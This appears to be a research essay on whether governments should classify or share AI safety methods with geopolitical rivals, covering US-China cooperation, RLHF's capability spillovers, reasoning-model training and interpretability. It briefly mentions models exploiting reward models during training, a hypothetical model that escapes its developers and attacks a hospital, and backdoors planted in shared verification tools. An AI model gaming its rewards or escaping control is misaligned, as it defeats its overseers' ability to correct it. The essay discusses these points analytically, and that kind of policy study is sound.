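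Even rivalry short of war can end this kind of help. According to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear security, the United States and China opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing ten years ago. Strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation there, although experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026. If Ding is right about complex technology, a government that wanted to share an intricate alignment method during a war would have to rely on contacts its scientists had made before the war.

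## The case for deciding field by field

Supporters of deciding field by field argue that safety research is too varied for a single rule, so either general secrecy or general openness would be wrong for a large share of it. For example, two hostile governments might agree on a safety method for checking how much computing power a data centre contains, even if neither would show the other its safety tests for a model's skill with nerve agents. In the sharing formula, *d* and *m* differ so much between methods that a government has to estimate them for each one.

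Bucknall and colleagues have worked out this view in some detail by asking in which areas of technical safety research geopolitical rivals can cooperate with the least risk. They are not writing about classification, but a government deciding what to classify would need to know many of the same things.

### Four risks of working with a rival

Joint safety research may have capability spillovers that improve the world's best AI systems. A state that wants those gains for itself would object to sharing them. If the gains are dangerous enough, the state may have reason not to do the research even on its own.

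A leading state also worries about losing its lead. The gap stays the same if both sides improve equally, but the follower may learn more than the leader, either from the results or from the expertise and equipment the leader supplies for the project.

Cooperation can also expose secrets unrelated to AI. Researchers need to know a country's networks well to estimate how much damage an AI system could do by hacking them, and few governments would share that knowledge with a rival.

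Finally, a malicious partner could exploit joint work by planting a backdoor (a hidden means of access) in software that both sides use, or by using shared computers for other purposes.

Gains in capability depend mainly on what the research contains, while leaks and sabotage depend more on how closely the two sides work together. Letting scientists publish a paper is therefore less risky for a government than inviting a rival's engineers into its laboratories, and ratings made for joint work probably overstate the danger of publication.

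### How four research areas compare

Bucknall and colleagues rate these risks in four areas where international cooperation has begun or has prominent supporters. The ratings are their own judgements, and none is higher than moderate.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
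| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or the hardware behind it, such as a developer's statement that it trained a model on a particular dataset. Confirming the claim does not improve the model. Some mathematical verification methods might uncover properties that the developer did not know about, but rivals can avoid those methods and check only facts they have agreed to reveal. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

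Leaks and sabotage are harder to rule out. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also see how its security works, and a rival that helps build the checking tool could plant a flaw and exploit it later to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying anyone who finds a flaw.

Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights from theft. In drafting them, participants mostly write down what they already know. Countries have long set cryptographic standards together while keeping their own implementations private, and standards for protecting weights could work similarly. The main danger is political, because states and companies use standard-setting to favour themselves. Chinese organisations, for example, have promoted standards that suit them at the International Telecommunication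 Union and then enforced them on foreign companies in China. Bucknall and colleagues regard such abuse as the exception.

Infrastructure covers shared computers and software for safety research. A computing cluster that can run large safety experiments can also train harmful systems, and building the cluster on top of national facilities may reveal how those facilities work. But a state is more likely to notice what its rival is doing on a machine they both use.

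Evaluations vary in how much sensitive information they involve. Testing a model for false or biased statements requires no state secrets, while testing its knowledge of biological or nuclear weapons may require many. Some tests also rely on elicitation techniques, which a rival could use to improve the performance of its own models.

Verification and protocols get the best ratings because both can rely on knowledge that the two sides already share or have agreed to reveal. This makes the ratings less useful for deciding what to classify than they look, since a government gains little by classifying what its rival already knows. The harder cases are new methods for training or understanding models, and Bucknall and colleagues rate neither RLHF nor interpretability.

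They also leave out the benefits of cooperating in each area, so in effect they estimate part of *m* and none of *d*. A riskier area might still be the better one to share if sharing it prevented more accidents, and they say their ratings are no reason to avoid cooperation on infrastructure or evaluations. They do not claim to have listed every risk, and they do not discuss war.

### What the United States and China have agreed to exchange

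American and Chinese scientists cooperate more than their governments do. Since 2017, China has supplied more foreign co-authors for American AI safety papers than any other country, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author. Officials from both governments met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI, and later that year the two presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

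Official US-China talks on AI resumed in September 2026. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described the planned meeting as the first devoted only to AI since Donald Trump returned to office. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the meeting took place within a round of trade consultations.

On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI, so the dialogue is not limited to systems that surpass people. The Chinese government calls the same talks the AI Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which give the purpose as exchanging views on "risks and benefits".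 The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026".

Neither announcement commits anyone to share technical methods. Even the incident channel is vague. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Bucknall and colleagues had argued a year earlier that an incident protocol needs to settle these points. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), in mid-November the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

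Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has suggested that the exchange might go further. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November he expected the two sides to share "best practices" for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. Some of these practices could be much more sensitive than others. A list of dangers that every developer should test for would be a protocol, and fairly safe to share. The prompts and tools that bring out a model's full hacking ability would be an elicitation method, which a rival could use at once.

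It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. The talks had not yet happened when EconoTimes reported on them on 17 November. Bessent had said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen two days later would advance the dialogue, and Xi used that meeting to call for coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control. But *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, does not mention a round of the dialogue.

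The United States already treats different parts of AI differently, if only roughly. It agreed to discuss incidents with China while restricting sales of advanced chips, and Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the restrictions caused fresh friction before the Shenzhen meeting. A topic as limited as incidents is a practical place to start. Godek and Elmgren argue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that the two countries can sustain talks on shared risks when meetings are regular and the scope is narrow. Going further would take expertise inside government. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process".

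### Uses that nobody has foreseen

Sorting research into fields requires officials to predict how people will use it, which can be hard. Bucknall and colleagues call the instruction "think step by step" a valuable technique for evaluations, but it also improved models' performance on many tasks, and developers now build it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. An official who released it as testing research would also have released a gain in usable capability, but preventing that would have required foreseeing the gain and classifying four words that any user might type by chance.

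The sensitivity of a whole field can change too. Bucknall and colleagues note that precautions which seemed enough for nuclear research before governments treated it as a security matter, or for AI in the early 2000s, may not be enough later.

Under a field-by-field policy, officials have to identify a plausible route to harm before they classify research. Advocates of secrecy would instead hold back anything whose uses are uncertain, because publication is permanent. Applied consistently, that rule would justify classifying nearly all research, since almost any result might have a use that nobody has thought of. Officials will sometimes miss a route to harm, but some of those mistakes will matter little because the result would soon have come out anyway. So many people try out prompts, for example, that a government could hardly have kept "think step by step" secret for long.

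A field may also be too large to judge as a whole. Evaluations rate worse than verification overall, yet a test for biased answers is probably safer to share than a verification scheme that depends on a chip's design. The physicists' committee that reviewed fission research in 1940 avoided this problem by judging individual papers. A government could do the same with alignment research, but it would need many more reviewers, and they would have to understand the work well enough to spot a military use its authors had missed.

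### What changes when a war begins

War would make some kinds of cooperation much more dangerous while barely affecting others. A government might tolerate an inspector learning how its data centres are protected in peacetime, but during a war that knowledge would help an enemy attack them. A jointly run computing cluster would probably close at once. Arrangements that depend on access can fail even without a war between their members. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021.

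A published definition of an AI incident contains nothing about either side's systems, so it helps an enemy no more in wartime than it did before. A peacetime decision to publish such material could therefore reasonably stand during a war, even though a decision to work on it together might not.

The incident channel falls between these cases. If a model escaped its developers and attacked a hospital in the enemy's country, both governments would have reason to establish quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. But the government sending the warning would be admitting that one of its systems had failed, and the enemy might suspect a trick. The September announcements do not say whether the channel would stay open in a war. An unofficial dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing has lasted through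 periods of high tension. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes this to mutual interest rather than trust. That is mildly encouraging, though it is much easier to keep talking through periods of tension than through a war.

### Harmless pieces and a sensitive whole

Suppose a developer lets a rival verify how much computing power it used to train a model, and separately publishes the model's score on a standard test. Each disclosure looks safe, but together they show how efficiently the developer trains its models. If the developer used 25 units of computing power to reach a score that takes the rival 100 units to reach, the rival learns that a method four times as efficient exists and that its own researchers should look for it. If one official handles verification and another handles evaluations, each could approve a disclosure without noticing what the two reveal together.

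US classification rules have long let officials classify a collection of unclassified items when the collection reveals something the separate items do not. In AI, though, a rival may be able to make such an inference without any official disclosure, since companies advertise their test scores and outsiders can estimate computing power from the size of a data centre.

Governments could reduce the risk by disclosing less precise information, as the Open Skies Treaty did by limiting the resolution of sensors. A verification tool might confirm only that a developer stayed below an agreed limit of 200 units, so the rival could not tell whether the model took 25 units or 150. This works only if the developer does not publish the exact figure, so at least one official would have to track everything the country discloses across all fields.

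## Does learning from human feedback raise capability as much as safety?

Learning from human feedback is the usual example of safety work with capability spillovers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled it up in 2017 to address a safety problem, and five years later OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, which had about 100 million monthly users within two months. The method made models far more usable, but it seems to have added little to what they can do at their best. An army would still want it, and a government probably could not have kept it from a rival for long.

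### From two answers to a trained model

Suppose a user asks for a one-paragraph explanation of inflation and the model writes two answers, a clear paragraph and a rambling page. A labeller chooses the paragraph. From thousands of such choices, developers fit a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score *r*. They adjust it to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected))

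The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. If the paragraph scores 1.2 and the page 0.4, the gap is 0.8. The reward model then predicts a 69 per cent chance that a person would choose the paragraph, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the chance would be 31 per cent and the loss 1.17, so training corrects the reward model more strongly when its scores contradict the labeller's choice. The gap between two chess players' ratings similarly predicts how often one will beat the other.

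The original model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates what people like, so with enough training the model would find answers that score well and are bad. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point, and train the model to maximise

*r* − β log(*p*(new) / *p*(old))

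Here *p*(new) and *p*(old) are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and an answer that scores 2.0 has become eight times as likely, the penalty subtracts 0.21, which leaves 1.79. If an answer scores 2.1 but has become a thousand times as likely, it subtracts 0.69, which leaves only 1.41.

### Robots, GPT-3 and GPT-4

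Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to give AI systems goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as cleaning a table. They tested their method on simulated robots and Atari games. They hid the real score from the program, which learned instead from contractors who watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one. After 700 comparisons, the program nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robot tasks. On the Atari games, which were harder, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. They also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour.

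Even this experiment slightly improved capability as a side effect. In the driving game Enduro, labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars, and the program did better than a similar one that learned from the game's own score.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. About 40 contractors wrote model answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked sets of four to nine of its answers to many other prompts. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then trained GPT-3 to score well on it, and called the result InstructGPT.

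People preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, people preferred InstructGPT's outputs 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The reinforcement learning took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to pre-train GPT-3.

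The small model answered the question the user had asked, though it had no more knowledge than the large one. Ouyang and colleagues note that GPT-3 could already do tasks such as answering questions about computer code, but needed more careful prompting. On one coding question they print, it gave the right answer about half the time. Following a user's request with less careful prompting is a large gain in usable capability.

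Human feedback also improved safety. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test of common misconceptions. When its answer was supposed to use only a supplied text, it made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Fewer fabrications also make a model more dependable, which improves both safety and usable capability. The toxicity results look more like obedience. InstructGPT wrote about 25 per cent less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, no less without that instruction, and much more when asked for toxic text. The researchers had told labellers to put helpfulness first during training, even when a user asked for something harmful.

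OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides the best evidence on peak capability. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7 per cent before RLHF and 74.0 per cent after. The multiple-choice format makes clear what form the answer should take, which removes most of the difficulty that RLHF is good at fixing, and almost no difference remains. The training did improve GPT-4's resistance to common falsehoods, but it also made the model's confidence less reliable. Before RLHF, answers to which GPT-4 gave a probability of 80 per cent were right about 80 per cent of the time. Afterwards the match was much looser, which might matter more to an intelligence analyst than to a chatbot user.

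### A safety method that improved mathematics

The alignment tax is the performance a model loses when developers make it safer. The tax is negative if the safer model also performs better. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reported such a case.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" compared two ways of training a reward model for mathematics. Outcome supervision judges only the final answer, while process supervision judges every step. The paper argued that process supervision is safer because it rewards reasoning that people have endorsed, whereas outcome supervision can reward bad reasoning that reaches a correct answer. Labellers marked 800,000 steps as good, bad or neutral. A version of GPT-4 then wrote many solutions to each test problem, and the reward model chose one. With process supervision, the chosen solution was right on 78.2 per cent of 500 competition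 problems. On newer exam questions in mathematics and science, it was right on 72.9 per cent with process supervision and 63.8 per cent with outcome supervision.

This is a clear case of a safety method with a capability spillover, though a narrower one than "negative alignment tax" suggests. The reward model only picked among solutions that GPT-4 had written, and Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use it to train GPT-4 further. An earlier study had found the two kinds of supervision about equal on grade-school problems. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, it used neither kind of learned reward model for mathematics or code, because it had seen models exploit such reward models in long training runs.

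### From human preferences to checkable answers

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Most gained their skill through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. DeepSeek described its version of this training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

Training began with a base model and hard questions in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded each answer for being correct and for following the required format. The training algorithm subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The model becomes more likely to write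 answers with positive values. If all 16 answers are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

R1-Zero, the first model produced by this training, improved its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. With a vote among several of its answers, it reached 86.7 per cent. Its answers grew longer and it began to check its own work, although nobody had shown it how to reason.

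| | InstructGPT | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | GPT-3 after it had imitated human answers | The base model, with no human examples |
| Source of reward | A network fitted to people's rankings | A program that checks the answer and its format |
| What counts as a good result | Beating the prediction of another large network | Beating the average of 16 answers |
| Penalty for drift | Yes | Yes, but the reference point moves every 400 steps |

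DeepSeek took the outline of the process from RLHF. A language model writes answers, something scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the score without letting the model change too much too quickly. DeepSeek's algorithm is a simplified form of the one InstructGPT used. But InstructGPT's algorithm came from general research on reinforcement learning, and programs had learned games by winning and losing long before anyone trained a chatbot. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes learning from checkable answers as an improvement on RLHF that needs no human feedback. RLHF's main contribution was probably to show that reinforcement learning works on large language models and to give engineers practice in using it.

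R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read, so DeepSeek added further stages to make the finished R1. In the last stage, it used preference rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led the model to exploit them. Over that stage, the AIME score rose only slightly, from 78.1 to 79.8 per cent, while the score on ArenaHard, a test of everyday requests, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. The GPT-4 exams had shown the same pattern. The preferences about helpfulness came from another DeepSeek model rather than from people, and that model chose between the answers in each of 66,000 pairs.

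### The dispute over Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, defended the research in 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers needed a working basic method before they could study how it fails, and that several more ambitious alignment proposals use the same parts. He thought the commercial effect was small, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and because companies would have developed RLHF themselves once it was worth money. He also argued that avoiding RLHF would have let people underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they noticed. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

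The essay appeared shortly after ChatGPT, and a commenter found the timing awkward. The commenter wrote that ChatGPT differed little from GPT-3 except for RLHF, that it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that its effect was comparable to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities.

Christiano replied that ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and that the underlying models had improved a good deal since GPT-3. He also pointed to the only modest differences he saw between two OpenAI models released before ChatGPT, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had trained the older one to imitate answers that human reviewers rated highly, and the newer one with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Because both models learned from human judgements, the comparison shows what reinforcement learning added but gives little evidence of how a model would do without any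 human feedback.

The commenter's counterexample was Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft launched in its search engine in early 2023, apparently without RLHF. If imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF, the commenter argued, Microsoft should have had a usable product. Others replied that Microsoft had trained it badly. Nobody in the exchange knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney, so the example is weak evidence for either side.

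The two sides were closer on the size of the effect than they sounded. Christiano accepted that $10 billion might be 2 to 5 per cent of a year's investment in AI, and estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The commenter put the delay at 8 to 16 weeks. Both estimates are guesses about the pace of the whole field, and a single rival without the method could have fallen further behind.

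Another commenter argued that if companies would have invented RLHF anyway, safety researchers achieved nothing by inventing it, and if companies wouldn't have, the researchers did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that doing something sooner has value, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. A government deciding whether to classify a method faces much the same dilemma.

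### Does the training add ability or bring it out?

The disagreement is partly about whether post-training creates new abilities or only makes existing abilities reliable. Researchers have studied this mostly in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where they can count successes.

One way to test whether training lets a model solve new problems is to give it many attempts at each problem before and after training. A model that solves a problem on 2 per cent of tries has a 99.4 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If training raises the success rate to 60 per cent, the model becomes far more useful, but it has not learned to solve anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on mathematics, programming and visual problems in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models solved more problems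 when each model had one try, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 tries. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, since a base model used valid reasoning at least once on 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems it solved.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a different experiment that points the same way. A small base model wrote its own answers, but wherever its first choice of next word, or piece of a word, differed from the trained model's, the trained model's choice was used instead. This happened at about 4 per cent of positions. On 120 AIME problems the base model scored 10.0 per cent and the trained model 19.3, and the mixture recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Just making the base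 model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35 per cent. The base model did not reliably make the trained model's few different choices unaided, and making it favour its own most likely answers did not help on these problems.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that the right training can go beyond the base model. It agrees that standard training mostly does not, because a problem the model never solves provides no reward to learn from, as DeepSeek's arithmetic also shows. It proposes changing which problems the model trains on and when. Yue and colleagues also expected better methods to break the limit. Their experiments and Zhang's used open models of modest size, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger training runs behind the strongest models of 2026.

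The distinction often matters less to an operator than to a scientist. A model that is right once in 256 tries is useful to a mathematician with an automatic proof checker, but not to a supply officer who has 256 plans for moving fuel and no quick way to tell which one works.

Whether training brings out existing ability or adds new ability matters for secrecy. If it mainly brings out what pre-training put there, the method's usefulness is limited by the recipient's base model. A rival with a strong base model would gain a lot from the method, but could get part of that gain by crude means, such as a well-chosen first word. Governments would then do better to protect the pre-trained weights than the method. If training adds new ability, the method is itself capability research, and the case for secrecy is stronger. But that case applies much more to training on checkable answers, which developers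 pursue for performance, than to RLHF.

Keeping methods secret also doesn't prevent others from training on a model's answers. Yue and colleagues found that a model can acquire new reasoning patterns this way from a stronger model, and a company that sells access to its model provides such answers every day.

### The alignment tax in current models

RLHF can also reduce some capabilities. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard reading comprehension tests and at translating French. Ouyang and colleagues removed most of the loss by mixing some of the original pre-training into the new training. They considered this important for safety, because developers may not adopt a method that makes their models much less capable.

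The tax is easiest to see today when developers teach reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that this training restored safe behaviour that reasoning training had eroded, but lowered accuracy on three reasoning tests. Training on flat refusals made the models safer than training on reasoned ones, but reduced accuracy more. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes the loss in its own tests as slight, but one model's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 82.2 to 65.5 per cent as the strength of alignment rose, while its truthfulness score rose from 56.4 to 61.1. Another model lost only about two points in mathematics. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the known remedies still left a small loss.

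Much of the safety tax may come from the choice of training examples. Developers often teach safety with text written by people or other models, which pulls the model away from its own way of reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the tax grew as the examples differed more from the model's own style. Rewriting them in that style improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2 per cent on one safety dataset and 21.2 per cent on another, compared with ordinary training on the originals, without making the models less safe. Ten examples were enough to teach a model to refuse. *SAVeR²* (2026), from November, proposes to avoid the tax by using checkable rewards for safety training too, so safety and capability researchers now borrow from each other.

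"Safety" therefore covers both teaching a model to follow instructions, which makes it more usable, and teaching it to refuse, which usually reduces its performance somewhat. An enemy army would copy the instruction-following but might leave out the refusals, and a government loses little by publishing a refusal method that the enemy does not want. The case for sharing methods that reduce the performance loss is stronger than it first appears, because they remove a reason for a rival to skip safety training and mostly restore performance that the rival could have kept by skipping it.

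### If the researchers had kept it secret

If OpenAI and DeepMind had withheld the 2017 paper, a rival would still have had most of the idea. Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of earlier work on learning from human ratings and rankings, and say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014. Their main contribution was to make that approach work at scale. This was cheap to reproduce, since training a program on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage.

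The rival would also have had time. RLHF became commercially important only once there were large language models to use it on, and InstructGPT did not appear until 2022. To delay anyone's chatbot, secrecy would have had to last five years and also cover OpenAI's later papers on language models.

Even then, the rival could have built a chatbot by other means. Models trained in other ways also worked, although people clearly preferred InstructGPT. They chose it about 73 per cent of the time over a version of GPT-3 trained only to imitate human answers, and a little under 80 per cent of the time over versions trained on two public collections of instructions.

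The best argument that secrecy would have helped is that other laboratories were slow to use RLHF even after it was published. Christiano's critic observed that before ChatGPT, no capabilities-focused laboratory had set up its own RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, which had many former OpenAI staff. If rivals ignored a published method for years, they might have taken a long time to invent it. But the delay also suggests that they adopted RLHF because of ChatGPT's success rather than the paper, and OpenAI could not have hidden that success while offering the product to the public. The product also spread some of the method's results. DeepSeek found that web pages in its pre-training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and thought its base model might have learned from them indirectly.

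Withholding the 2017 paper alone would probably have delayed a well-funded rival by a few months at most. Withholding the later papers too, and keeping ChatGPT off the market, might have delayed the rival by a year or two, but would have denied the product to everyone else. The delay to reasoning models would probably have been shorter, because a rival could have gone straight from game-playing programs to checkable mathematics problems without asking people which answer they preferred.

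## Does interpretability help build stronger models?

Interpretability has helped researchers improve AI models, but the documented gains are much smaller than those from learning from human feedback. Understanding how a model works can help researchers design a better network, train a model on signals from inside it, or change its behaviour directly while it runs. The best-known case of better design began with research into how language models continue a pattern they have just read.

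### From induction heads to new architectures

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). They use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens when predicting the next one. Each layer contains many attention heads, small units that pick out different earlier tokens.

Suppose a story begins "The Zorvak landed at dawn" and later continues "Everyone fled from the Zor". The name is invented, so a transformer cannot have memorised it, but it will still predict "vak" next. It does this with an induction head, a circuit that continues a repeated pattern. A head in an early layer labels each token with the one before it, so the first "vak" carries the label "came after Zor". When "Zor" appears again, a head in a later layer finds the token with that label and makes "vak" more likely.

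*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) argues that such circuits account for most of a transformer's in-context learning, its ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt without any change to its weights. The paper measures this ability by subtracting a model's average error on the 50th token of a text from its average error on the 500th. If the errors are 2.5 and 2.1, the score is −0.4, which means the model predicts better with more text to draw on. The work came from Anthropic and had a safety motive, since in-context learning makes it harder to anticipate how a model will behave after a long prompt.

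Other researchers wanted to replace attention because it compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. State space models carry forward a running summary instead, and their computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, but they were worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small tests to find out why. In the induction test, a model reads a string of symbols containing a special marker. When the marker appears again at the end, the model has to repeat the symbol that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and has to answer "2".

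The older state space designs did badly, and Fu and colleagues concluded that they could not remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens across the text. Their new layer, H3, combines two state space models to do both. One shifts its memory along one step at a time, so the layer can detect what came just before. The other holds a value for the rest of the text. The layer multiplies their outputs by other signals from the text to control what it stores and when it releases it.

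The table compares the designs on the two tests and on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction test (% right) | Associative recall (% right) | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
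| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | not applicable |

H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer, and a version of H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer by one point. But Gated State Spaces, which had failed the induction test, beat the transformer by 0.8 points when it also had two attention layers. Most of the H3 hybrid's advantage therefore came from combining attention layers with state-space layers, and H3's design, which the tests inspired, added only 0.2 points.

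In *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Poli, Massaroli and colleagues made the tests harder by using longer texts and more symbols. On associative recall over 131,000 tokens, their Hyena design was right 97.2 per cent of the time, while none of the other designs that could run at that length exceeded 2.3 per cent. The designs ranked in the same order on the small tests as on a large body of ordinary text, so researchers could use the tests to screen ideas with little computation. With about 335 million weights, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20 per cent less training computation. Its core operation also ran 100 times as fast as highly optimised attention on texts of 64,000 tokens, but a post from the designers' Stanford laboratory (Hazy Research, *Hyena Hierarchy*, 2023) shows no speed advantage below about 6,000 tokens. US Army and Navy research offices helped pay for the work, along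 with civilian agencies and many companies.

The interpretability research probably shortened the search for these designs, but it does not seem to have been essential. The designers took one of their two tests from it, along with a reason to believe that both tests mattered. But researchers had used associative recall to test the memory of neural networks for years before anyone described induction heads, and the older designs did poorly on that test too. Most of H3's components came from earlier work on state space models and more efficient forms of attention. If Anthropic had kept its paper secret, engineers could still have noticed that their models were bad at recall, though they might have taken longer to see why it mattered.

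Mamba, a state space model from 2023, builds on H3, and several companies have since released models that combine state space layers with attention. Interpretability deserves some credit for these models too, but less as ordinary engineering contributes more of the improvement.

Some later findings have no reported use in building models. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that, in a simplified transformer, the training time needed for an induction head to form grows with the square of the text's length. This result might one day help someone plan a training run.

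Interpretability appears to have done more to strengthen models if the term is defined broadly. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, credits sustained study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements". Its definition of interpretability includes the informal analysis, based on intuition and trial and error, that engineers do to make models work better. A government that classified alignment research would probably not classify that work.

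### Training on signals from inside a model

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to estimate something about the model, such as how likely its current claim is to be false. Researchers first used probes to monitor models. More recently, they have begun to use them as a source of reward in training, which could help on tasks where no program can check the answer.

The best-documented case is *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at the company Goodfire trained Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion weights, to retract or correct claims it had fabricated. They had Gemma answer questions that call for many facts, and a stronger model with web search marked each claim as supported or not. They then trained one probe to find factual claims in Gemma's answers and another to recognise the fabricated ones. When the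 second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes graded the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning made the better ones more likely.

The complete system fabricated 58 per cent less than the original model. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, 13 from the corrections themselves, and 35 from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, so that later sentences did not build on a mistake. Much of that last gain needed no reinforcement learning. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary for general readers, reports that inserting corrections reduced the untrained model's fabrications by 24.9 per cent.

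Using the probes to provide rewards cost about $3,800 for the first 300 steps of training, while having the stronger model check every correction would have cost an estimated $344,000. The probes were also better at choosing among Gemma's corrections than Gemma was when asked to grade them in words, by nearly 15 percentage points with 256 candidates. Gemma's internal activity evidently contained information about its mistakes that did not appear in its answers.

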